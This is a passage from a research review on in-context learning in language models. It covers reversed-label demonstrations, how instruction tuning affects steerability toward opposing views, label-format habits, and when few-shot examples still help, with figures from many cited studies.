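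Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. For LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label on all nine tasks. The drop on film reviews was 0.51, so the typical probability of the correct label fell by about 40 per cent. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed such effects because they measured only accuracy, used a fixed 16 demonstrations, and tested just one model above 20 billion parameters. Performance on some tasks may also have been close to chance even with correct labels.

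The same experiment included Falcon models with and without instruction tuning. Four of the nine tasks compare pairs of sentences, and smaller models struggled to beat chance on them. On the other five, random labels hurt the tuned model less than its base in nine of ten comparisons. For the 40-billion-parameter models, random labels lowered log-probability on film reviews by 0.34 for the base and 0.25 for the tuned version, and on hate speech by 0.18 for the base and 0.02 for the tuned version. So the tuned models' answers depended less on the demonstrated labels, as with PaLM, although the differences were mostly modest.

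Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, shows that the choice of label words can matter a lot even when their correctness matters little. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", six base models with up to 8 billion parameters identified descriptions of dogs at most 12 per cent of the time, against 51 to 86 per cent with a balanced mix of labels. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models assigned those words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian account, because assorted nonsense is uninformative and should leave the prior in place. But a Bayesian could also infer from such a prompt that the answer is always one of the nonsense words, which is close to what the models did.

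Both Liu and Min and colleagues find that demonstrations show a model which words are possible answers. Reversing the labels leaves the possible answers the same, so knowing them can't help the model. It has to learn which label goes with which input.

### Small open models under inverted labels

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks and concluded that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. With inverted demonstrations, the rate is

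P(prediction = true label and prediction = inverted label).

No prediction can satisfy both conditions. For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the inverted label is NEG, and the model outputs only one of them. The tasks with three or four labels have the same problem, because the inversion moves every label to the next one. Even a model that followed the inverted rule perfectly would score zero, so the rate can't be used to learn anything about the models.

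Krishna Kumar's abstract describes the override rate as correctness under the flipped meanings. That would be the share of predictions that match the inverted label, which the paper reports separately as "prompt alignment". This share is far from zero. After eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the inverted label for 52.6 per cent of film reviews in one dataset.

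The study's accuracy figures also allow a comparison between that Llama model and its base. The figures below are for the five datasets with two labels, with eight demonstrations. Krishna Kumar left out answers that were neither label, so the share of answers that followed the inverted labels is 100 minus the accuracy under inversion.

| Dataset | Base, ordinary labels | Base, inverted labels | Tuned, ordinary labels | Tuned, inverted labels |
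|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2% | 41.1% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 77.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 71.1% | 54.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% |

Inverting the labels lowered accuracy by an average of 36 points for the base model and 26 for the tuned model. The tuned model followed the inverted labels less than the base model did on four of the five datasets, all except the paraphrase dataset. The difference is in the same direction as in the PaLM result, but it is smaller, and the tuned model's accuracy did fall slightly below 50 per cent on three datasets.

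The experiment also stopped at eight demonstrations, whereas Wei and colleagues used 32. On SST-2, the tuned model's accuracy with inverted labels was 86.6, 76.4, 68.6 and 47.4 per cent with one, two, four and eight demonstrations. It was still falling steeply at eight, so the figures do not support the claim that such models cannot flip their labels. Results for the other models varied. On IMDB, the tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters fell to 37.0 per cent, though its accuracy with ordinary labels was only 76.0 per cent. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters still scored 81.6 per cent on SST-2 with inverted labels, so it mostly ignored them. The 1-billion and 12-billion versions both followed them more.

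There is another difficulty in interpreting the comparison. Krishna Kumar's prompts open with an instruction such as to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG. With inverted demonstrations, the instruction asks for one answer and the demonstrations imply the other. A tuned model that gives the ordinary label may be following the instruction, which is also guidance from the user. Wei and colleagues mostly avoided this conflict by using a bare input and output layout. (Whether an instruction can itself change the labels is a matter for the next section.)

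The prompt's layout may also matter. Krishna Kumar used the same plain template, ending in "Label:" or "Topic:", for base and tuned models. When Liu gave tuned models plain prompts whose demonstrations all had the same misleading label, their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. Adding the chat template reduced this drop to 18 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With the template, a Qwen model did better with the misleading labels than with the balanced ones. Liu suspects this is a side effect of the template on the output probabilities. Two models are weak evidence, but the results suggest that a plain prompt can make a tuned model look more responsive to demonstrations than it would be in an ordinary chat.

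### Whether more demonstrations are enough

Kossen and colleagues added demonstrations up to the limit of what each model could read, and performance levelled off when the labels opposed the model's initial preference. Extra wording in the prompt helped somewhat, but no prompt they tried got the models to follow the new labels fully. This differs from the invented example above, which treats the prior as a fixed obstacle, so that the tuned model needs only three more demonstrations to make the reversed rule the more probable one.

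*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives more support to the idea of a fixed obstacle. In its test with financial news and three sentiment labels, the model eventually gave the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. A formula that adds up the evidence from demonstrations and from direct changes to the model's activations predicted the probability of flipping with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data.

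Results on other tasks are just as mixed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. When "Yes" and "No" were swapped, demonstrations alone worked very poorly, while fine-tuning on the swapped labels worked much better. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection. Some of these models use a state-space design, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier word. Models with attention gained the most from more demonstrations.

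These experiments differ in model, task and number of demonstrations, so they may not conflict. A levelling-off does suggest that each added demonstration has less effect than the one before. Kossen and colleagues also found that models give more weight to demonstrations near the query. In a long prompt, the early examples might then add little evidence, and the product of equal factors would overstate the effect of many demonstrations.

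### Larger and newer models

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim that larger models respond more to the labels in a prompt, with evidence from Llama base and chat models on five language tasks. Shi and colleagues explain the result with the kind of one-layer linear network that Zhang and colleagues analysed. They represent model size by the rank of a weight matrix, which limits how many directions of the input the network can use. The best network of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and discards the rest. A small network therefore ignores what the labels imply about the minor directions, while a large one uses that information, including any errors in it. Shi and colleagues describe the larger models as more easily distracted by noise, but the same sensitivity helps a user who reversed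 the labels on purpose.

Nobody appears to have published a reversed-label test of a frontier text model from 2025 or 2026, with or without step-by-step reasoning, so it is unknown whether the PaLM result holds for current assistants. The nearest evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict what models usually learn. For example, a model asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has may answer "2". With 16 demonstrations of the same task, accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 3 points for either version. Smaller versions gained less, and shuffling the demonstrations'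 labels made little difference to them.

So demonstrations can overcome a strong prior in a large recent model, and larger models again do better. But the picture test differs from a reversed-label test, which requires the model to call praise "negative". In the picture test, the answer "3" is true and every word in the prompt keeps its usual meaning. The demonstrations bring out an ability to count legs that the model already has, so this is closer to elicitation than to steering.

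Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied a different conflict, between two parts of the same prompt, in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* Models had to predict numbers from a hidden linear rule. A description in the prompt gave an estimate of the rule and stated how precise and how reliable the estimate was. The prompt could also include demonstrations that confirmed or contradicted the description. When one description in ten was about the wrong rule, the three models tested with reasoning enabled relied less on a description that the demonstrations contradicted. Without reasoning, every model made far less use of a very precise description than an ideal Bayesian would.

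Reasoning therefore seems to improve how a model weighs one part of a prompt against another. With reversed labels, however, the demonstrations conflict with information in the model's weights, and the prompt doesn't indicate how reliable that information is. Reasoning might still help, because a model could write out the reversed rule and then apply it as an explicit instruction. A test would need to record both the stated rule and the final label, since a model might state the rule correctly and still give the ordinary label.

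## Can a tuned model take a perspective it was trained away from when told to?

A tuned model often cannot take the opposite perspective if its training favoured only one side of a question and it has to choose between two ready-made answers. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models to favour one side. By the end of training, one model chose the trained answer on almost every question, even when the prompt told it to follow the opposite principle without exception. Released models go through much broader training and generally respond to an instruction to take a view, but they do so better for some views than for others.

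With reversed demonstrations, the model has to work out the rule from examples. An instruction states the rule, so a failure to follow it is harder to blame on weak evidence in the prompt.

### Training toward one side

The two-option questions described earlier come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and student researchers checked. They cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures: attitudes to hierarchy, individualism, uncertainty, competition, the long term and indulgence. One question about uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Both answers are reasonable, so a model has no factual reason to refuse either.

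For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each end, giving twelve copies per model and training method. They used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used direct preference optimisation for GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model for Llama-3.1. In the training prompts, they asked only which action the model would take and never told it to adopt a view.

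The researchers trained the model on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family. They tested checkpoints from throughout training, both with a neutral prompt and with steering prompts. Each steering prompt described one end of the dimension as a decision principle and told the model to follow it even against its own preference. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer in both directions.

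### How quickly the default and the steering changed

The figures below are for supervised training of Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve copies. An epoch, one pass through the training questions in both answer orders, took 438 to 508 updates. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the free-form answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| | Before training | After 48 updates | After 1,314 updates |
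|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable questions, multiple choice | 88% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Free-form answers with no instruction (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 |
| Free-form answers when told to take the opposing side (7 = opposing side) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 |

The models' default answers changed before their steerability did. Within a small fraction of the first epoch, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every held-out multiple-choice question when the prompt was neutral. Llama-3.1 also lost most of its steerability early, within 48 updates, or about a tenth of an epoch. When steering failed on a multiple-choice question, the model chose the trained answer whichever side the prompt specified.

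The effect extended to topics that were not in the training questions. In the final Llama-3.1 models, steerability was 0.5 per cent on new questions about familiar topics and 1 per cent on questions about work and family, which were new topics. So the models had learned a general preference rather than only memorising answers.

In the five dimensions where Llama-3.1 leaned one way at the start, steerability fell faster in the copy trained against that lean. This is the reverse of what prior odds alone would predict, because training a model further in the direction it already leans should sooner make the opposite answer too improbable for a prompt to elicit. The likely reason is that supervised training changes the weights more when the target answer is improbable, so it changed the copy trained against the lean more.

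Some models with a strong default could still be steered. With direct preference optimisation, GPT-4.1 mini had an almost completely one-sided default at every setting of β, the parameter that weakens the penalty for leaving the starting model. But steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 per cent at β = 20. A neutral prompt would not have revealed that the β = 0.5 model could still serve a user with the opposing view while the β = 20 model mostly could not.

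Reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 gave a similar result on multiple-choice questions. Steerability declined at every β, and faster when β was larger. The default hardly moved at β = 5, where the final models chose the trained side on 52 per cent of questions. At β = 1,000, they chose it on 92 per cent.

Dierking and colleagues also used these runs to test what happens when the people whose preferences train the reward model disagree. They simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. With 25 per cent reversed, the default at the strongest setting was as one-sided as before (93 per cent, against 92 per cent with none reversed). The reward model had learned the majority view and applied it to most questions, so the minority's preferences almost disappeared from the training signal. With 45 per cent reversed, the figure was still 70 per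 cent.

The multiple-choice results from reinforcement learning may be a poor guide to what the models would actually write. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, but many of the trained models gave little probability to either. At β = 10, the two letters together had only 13 per cent on average. The supervised results are more reliable, because steerability was at most 0.9 per cent even in the six copies that still gave the letters at least 80 per cent of the probability. Each configuration was trained only once, so how much the results would vary between training runs is unknown.

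### Why free-form answers held out longer

After 1,314 updates, the supervised Llama-3.1 models almost never chose the opposing option when told to. Their free-form answers to the same questions, however, still leaned toward the opposing side, with an average rating of 4.89. GPT-4.1 mini's steerability lasted longer. In a sample of 75 free-form answers per checkpoint, it stayed high for most of training and declined only at the last two checkpoints.

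Dierking and colleagues do not test what causes the gap. Scoring explains a little of it, because a multiple-choice answer is marked pass or fail while a rating can fall gradually. But scoring cannot explain why the same model picks one side from a list and argues for the other in prose.

A better explanation is that the training acted directly on multiple choice, by raising the probability of a particular sentence after a prompt that listed two. A free-form answer follows a different prompt and can begin in many ways, and once its opening words express one view, the rest tends to continue with that view. The free-form steering instruction also differed in that it told the model to write as though the view were its own and long held.

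If this is right, the further a prompt was from the fine-tuning format, the less the training had changed the response to it, which helped the user here. Even so, free-form answers given without an instruction had already moved about 70 per cent of the way from neutral to the trained end of the scale.

Under reinforcement learning, free-form steerability fell with longer training, and a weaker penalty did not prevent this. After 48 updates, scores at all settings were still close to the starting score of 6.28. By the end they had fallen to between 4.3 and 5.5, generally furthest at the weaker settings (4.31 at β = 10, against 5.38 at β = 1,000). This is the opposite of the multiple-choice result. Some of the loss may therefore be general damage from long training on a narrow task rather than an effect of the one-sided preference. A run of the same length on evenly split answers would help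 separate the two.

### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that fails to take the requested view may be unable to identify which answer fits it (a "can't" failure), or it may be able to identify that answer but give the other one anyway (a "won't" failure). To distinguish them, Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test. They describe one end of the dimension to the model, show it the two actions, and ask which action fits the description, stating that the question is not about the model's own preference. Someone who never plans a holiday can still say which option would suit a planner. A question counts as recognised only if the model picks the correct action for the descriptions of both ends.

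Recognition and steerability mostly declined together. In the supervised Llama-3.1 models, recognition fell from 76 per cent to 11 per cent. When a model failed the recognition test on a question, steering rarely worked on it either, so most steering failures were "can't" failures by this definition. On a smaller set of questions, the models recognised the right answer but did not give it.

The researchers, with good reason, do not claim that models become less steerable because they lose recognition. The two tests use nearly the same prompt and the same pair of answers, so a model with a strong tendency to choose the trained answer will choose it in the recognition test too, and fail for that reason alone. A model that guessed at random would pass about 25 per cent of the time, since it has to be right twice. A score of 11 per cent is well below that, which suggests that the models often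 gave the same answer to both descriptions.

The free-form results also make it unlikely that the knowledge was gone, since a model that can still argue for the opposing side must have some idea of what that side would say. Brief further training on recognition questions also restored both abilities, which is easier to explain if the knowledge had survived. It is fair to say that the model couldn't take the opposing perspective in the test, but the reason may be a habit strong enough to override the question more than a loss of understanding.

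A second dataset gives a more direct reason to doubt that steerability depends mainly on recognition. The researchers repeated the supervised experiment with 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. Before this training, the model gave the liberal answer to 82 per cent of the held-out questions, and steerability was only 46 per cent. Training toward one group lowered steerability to 31 per cent, even though recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition was very low at the start, however, so its rise may only mean that training on the survey taught the model something about the two groups.

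### How far this applies to released models

Dierking and colleagues trained on only one side of a single cultural value, which is not how assistants are built, and they say they did not intend to describe deployed models. This simplification let them attribute the loss of steerability to the training signal, but it also left out prompts that ask for different roles and views, paired with answers that comply. Ordinary post-training includes such examples, which reward a model for following the instruction and could preserve steerability even as the default becomes more one-sided.

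Evidence from released models is consistent with a mixed effect. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Each prompt described a person and asked for a choice between two answers. The researchers changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the log-odds of the two answers moved.

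Post-training changed the average size of these effects by a factor of between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. So post-training does not generally make a model less sensitive to the persona in a prompt, and can make it much more sensitive. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of the persona's gender in all three tasks. This weakening is not necessarily a fault, since developers may want a model to rely less on gender.

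Persona effects can grow without making a model easier to steer, because the model's default preference may grow as well. Suppose a base model gives a bold investment log-odds of −1 when the persona is cautious and +0.5 when the persona is a risk-taker. The effect is 1.5, and the more probable answer changes with the persona. If the values after training are −4 and −1, the effect has doubled to 3, but the model now prefers the safe investment for both personas. These invented numbers show how the growth in persona effects that Zhou and colleagues measured could coexist with the lower steerability that Sorensen and colleagues found in tuned models.

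A responsive model can also respond in the wrong way. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of models with human survey answers, the trained model in each pair was always more responsive, but it sometimes matched real people's answers less well. Adjusting the models' overall confidence removed most of this disadvantage, but it did not correct cases where the model had the order of the groups wrong, for example by making one group more favourable to a policy than another when the survey found the opposite.

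Some views are harder to elicit than others. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The test uses 62 propositions to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Without a persona, most of the models leaned left and libertarian. The researchers then used many different wordings to ask the models to answer as a centrist or as a member of each of the four quadrants.

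Larger models separated the personas more clearly, but the authoritarian-left persona failed to move most models toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. The authoritarian-right persona also requires a change on both axes, yet the failure was specific to the authoritarian left, so distance from the default does not explain it. Perhaps the models associate left-wing views so strongly with social liberalism that "left" in the persona cancels part of the effect of "authoritarian". If so, a fuller description of the person might work better than a label. Debevc and colleagues cite earlier work by Lutz and colleagues that found detailed descriptions worked better for personas with unusual combinations of views.

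The result for small models is harder to interpret. Debevc and colleagues show that random answers and a tendency to pick the first option both average out to the centre of the political compass. A small model that stays near the centre under every persona may be responding very little to the propositions. If so, it has no political default to overcome.

*STEER-BENCH* (2025) tests whether a model can answer as one Reddit community would and not as a contrasting one would, using 30 pairs of communities and more than 5,500 multiple-choice questions. Models fell well short of the human-aligned answers, especially on ideologically sensitive subjects. A model might fail because its default view is too strong or because it knows too little about the community, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

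Resistance may also be deliberate. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measured how much a model's support for restricting a right changed between a prompt that favoured government power and one that favoured individual rights. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was easy to steer in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in only some languages. A developer might well train a model not to endorse restrictions on rights on request, which would make this a "won't" failure. But a deliberate policy should apply in every language, so the variation suggests that at least part of the resistance is a side effect of training.

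Of these four studies, only the one by Zhou and colleagues compares the same models before and after post-training. The others show that instructions steer released models unevenly, but they can't show that post-training is the cause.

### Instructions that conflict with a habit

An instruction can also conflict with a habit unrelated to values. For example, a user can tell the model to write "negative" for a favourable review, instead of showing it demonstrations with reversed labels.

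*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on nine classification datasets, with no demonstrations in the prompt. A verbalizer is the mapping from a dataset's categories to the words the model should output. In the natural condition, the words had their usual meanings, so a favourable review was labelled with a word such as "positive" or "yes". In the neutral condition, the words were unrelated to the task, such as "foo" or "lake". The unnatural condition swapped the natural words, so that "positive" meant an unfavourable review.

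ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones. With unnatural words, their accuracy was 11.8 and 15.7 points lower. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two older families of instruction-tuned models, scored below chance. In the hardest version, which swapped the datasets' own category names, even GPT-4 did no better on average than random guessing.

That average is misleading, because GPT-4 was not guessing. On a dataset of film reviews, its accuracy was only 5 points lower with the swapped labels than with the normal ones. On SICK, a dataset that tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, accuracy dropped by 99 points, so the model must almost never have given the requested word.

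GPT-4 could reverse a familiar label when told to, but only on some tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that judging the relation between two sentences takes more reasoning, which leaves the model less able to swap the label at the same time. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step greatly improved its results on such tasks but did little for sentiment, which supports this explanation. Even then, it remained 24.3 points below its accuracy with the ordinary labels. The tests used the March 2023 versions and 100 examples per dataset, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but whether a model can override a habit may still depend on what else the prompt asks it to do.

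A later study, *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025), used instructions that don't contradict the meaning of any word. Lim and Lim gave 20 instruction-tuned open models ordinary multiple-choice questions and told them to answer with only the label of the right option. The labels varied among letters, Arabic numerals and Roman numerals, while everything else stayed the same. An answer was correct only if it matched the right label exactly.

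| Labels | Average accuracy on MMLU | Models below chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | 0 of 20 |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | 5 of 20 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | 10 of 20 |

MMLU tests general knowledge, and the models did not know less when the labels changed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, they gave one of the permitted labels 99 per cent of the time with Arabic numerals, 51 per cent with letters and 44 per cent with Roman numerals. Many replied with an Arabic numeral when told to use a letter. If such replies count as acceptable, the number of models with more than 80 per cent acceptable answers rises from 7 to 13.

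The instruction did have some effect. When Lim and Lim removed it, accuracy on MMLU fell by 10.8 points with Roman numerals and 1.9 with Arabic ones. It also fell by 5.7 points with letters, but that drop was not statistically significant. The instruction helped most where the habit was weakest, but it did not come close to removing the difference between the formats.

Exact matching probably exaggerates the problem, because it scores a minor lapse, such as naming the right option but adding its text, the same as a wrong choice. The two Phi-3 models scored about 64 per cent with Arabic numerals and practically zero with letters, which looks more like a fixed quirk of output than a general inability to follow directions. Lim and Lim also compressed every model to 4-bit precision and tested the largest ones on only 5 per cent of the questions.

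Post-training also doesn't appear to be the main source of this preference. Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base models on MMLU-Pro, with and without examples in the prompt. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label formats in only five. They conclude that the preference comes from pretraining and that tuning often fails to remove it.

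They also added three worked examples that used the requested labels. Across the 20 models, the share of permitted answers with letters rose only from 51 to 58 per cent, which was not significant. But some individual models changed much more, in both directions. The share rose from 15 to 79 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and fell from 97 to 80 per cent for a Qwen model with 14 billion.

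## For which tasks do examples in the prompt still help?

Examples still help an instruction-tuned model when they clearly show something it would not have assumed. They add little when the model would have answered correctly without them, and some correct examples lower its accuracy. The damage from instruction tuning is most visible on tasks with many reasonable answers, where the model has to learn from the prompt which of them a particular person or process would give.

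### Predicting a particular person or process

The main evidence on such tasks comes from Spectrum Suite, a collection of over 90 tasks that Sorensen and colleagues built from more than 40 data sources. Few of the tasks have a single correct answer. In some, the model predicts how one person would answer a survey, rate a film or judge whether a comment is hateful. In others, it produces another item from a set of interchangeable texts, such as haikus, or the next result of a random process, such as tossing a biased coin. A prompt usually describes the task and then gives examples from the same person or process.

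The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Both versions saw the same examples, in prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. The researchers tried three prompt formats with each tuned model. Llama did best with the plain format, while Gemma and Qwen did best with a long chat prompt explaining that the outputs came from a possibly random process, which the model should imitate. Qwen's chat prompts included an empty reasoning section, so it answered without reasoning first.

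Accuracy is how often the model's most likely answer was right. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so lower is better. For comparison, the researchers ran the same experiment on eight ordinary benchmarks of general capability, including tests of science, reading comprehension and film-review sentiment.

| Tasks and measure | Comparisons | Tuned worse | No significant difference | Tuned better |
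|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering, loss on fixed answers (Gemma, Qwen) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, loss on fixed answers (Llama) | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Steering, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General capability, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The published counts in both accuracy rows add up to one less than the total.) Two of the seven improvements on steering tasks were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a skill close to what preference training teaches.

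The contrast between the two kinds of task is clear, but the counts are based on how well the two versions did with examples, so they don't measure how much the examples helped. A tuned model that did worse than its base may already have been behind without examples, and one that did better on a science test may have done so without any help from them.

The accuracy losses also varied widely between tasks. Sorensen and colleagues set aside some tasks to test their own training method, Spectrum Tuning, and five of these were multiple choice. On those five, the tuned version was less accurate than the base in nine of 15 comparisons and more accurate in six, and the average change was almost zero. So the significant losses must come mostly from other tasks in the collection.

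### Why loss worsened more than accuracy

One of the five tasks uses the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The prompt contains up to 21 of one respondent's answers, and the model predicts the next. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent after tuning, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The base model typically assigned the respondent's real answer a probability of about 22 per cent, while the tuned model assigned it less than 2 per cent.

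Accuracy can stay level while loss rises because accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose two models choose among five answers, and both are right 42 per cent of the time. The first model always gives its first choice a probability of 42 per cent and each of the others 14.5 per cent. The second gives its first choice 99.6 per cent and each of the others 0.1 per cent. The first model's loss is 1.48. The second's is 4.01, because whenever its first choice is wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 per cent.

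The change in Gemma matters little to users who take only the top answer, but it matters a great deal to those who draw many samples or need reliable confidence estimates. Part of the added loss may be repairable. If the model is overconfident, flattening its probabilities to the same degree in every prediction would lower the loss without changing its top answers.

On the same survey task, Llama's accuracy fell slightly more than Gemma's, from 41.6 to 39.4 per cent, but its loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76. Instruction tuning therefore does not always cause extreme overconfidence.

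Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lower steerability but test none of them. Tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override, optimise too heavily for tasks with a single correct answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. They suggest comparing models after each stage of post-training, which would at least show whether supervised tuning or reinforcement learning lowers steerability.

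One of their own results fits the second explanation better than the first. In the "number game", people see a few numbers and judge whether another belongs to the same set, and the model predicts their judgements. Gemma's accuracy rose slightly after tuning, from 64.3 to 65.6 per cent, but its loss more than doubled, from 0.705 to 1.80. A strong prior in favour of the wrong answers should have lowered accuracy, whereas a general tendency to put nearly all the probability on one answer would raise the loss even if accuracy improved.

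Examples did help the tuned models vary their answers. The researchers wrote 22 tasks with many valid outputs, such as naming a colour or a prime number, drew 100 outputs from each model, and counted the different valid ones. Given only a description, the tuned models averaged 11.7. Three examples raised this to 20.7, still less than half the base models' average of 44.2 with examples. Without examples, the base models averaged only 5.8 because they seldom produced a valid answer.

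### Ignored, or not needed?

For tasks with one right answer, comparing the same tuned model with and without examples is more informative. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a harder set of math problems. Every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The few-shot prompts also included worked solutions, usually eight.

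After Cheng and colleagues corrected a scoring problem, recent models mostly did as well or better without worked solutions in the prompt, whichever of seven methods the researchers used to choose the examples. Where models did score higher with examples on GSM8K, the difference was around 0.2 points. The problem was that common scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it often misread answers that the model had put in a box as instructed. The worked solutions had seemed to help because they led models to finish in a way the software could read.

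Worked solutions in the prompt still significantly improved the accuracy of weaker models: Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the first-generation Qwen model of the same size, and Llama-3.2 with 1 billion. All of these are instruction-tuned, so tuning alone does not make examples useless. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions supplied intermediate steps that these models could not reliably produce themselves.

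Cheng and colleagues then corrupted the worked solutions by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models hardly fell. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples and rely on the instruction.

But, as with the conventionally labelled film reviews, accuracy alone cannot show whether a model ignores the examples or processes them but gets no useful new information from them. The scoring problem is evidence that the models did use the examples, because the examples changed how they wrote their answers.

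Another of the experiments is better evidence that models ignore some of what examples show. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that checks and revises its work as it goes. The Qwen2.5 models did not pick up this self-reflection. Its absence is informative even if they did not need it to solve the problems, because the examples visibly demonstrated it and the models did not normally do it. A good test would use examples that show a distinctive but harmless habit and count how often it appears in the output.

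*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this account. Without examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points below its base model on GSM8K. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, the gap was 3.9 points. The examples raised the tuned model's score by about 33 points, from 58 to 91.5 per cent.

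The low starting score is suspicious, however. Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and it seems unlikely that a model of this size would fail all 20 on four in ten grade-school problems. A mismatch between the model's answer format and the scoring software, like the one Cheng and colleagues found, is a more likely cause. Munjal and colleagues also found that changing the scoring software on another set of mathematics problems shrank the gap between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B from 10.8 points to 0.8. They used different sampling methods for base and tuned models, so the gap does not measure the effect of tuning alone.

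Results from models that read images as well as text are closer to those of Cheng and colleagues. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on nine tasks, such as counting objects and describing where they are. The tuned models did well without examples, and gained little or got worse with up to eight, even when the examples resembled the query. Adding written reasoning to the examples often lowered accuracy. But a 7-billion-parameter model wrote that reasoning, and when it got an answer wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked for a new explanation. Some of the explanations may therefore have been poor examples to follow.

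This is consistent with the large gains that Wang and colleagues measured on edited pictures, such as the three-legged peacock, because their demonstrations made a large difference only where the model's usual answer was wrong.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that the choice of examples can matter a great deal even on familiar tasks, so tuned models do not simply ignore them. They gave tuned models 32 film-review examples with correct labels, then replaced a growing share of them with edited versions that were also correctly labelled. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. The reviews to be classified did not change, and every prompt included an explicit instruction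 to do sentiment analysis.

With all 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 56.9 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2 to 66.0 per cent, averaged over 100 random runs. Some models did worse with the edited examples than with no examples. Replacing the reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy only mildly, so a general disruption of the prompt does not explain the large drops.

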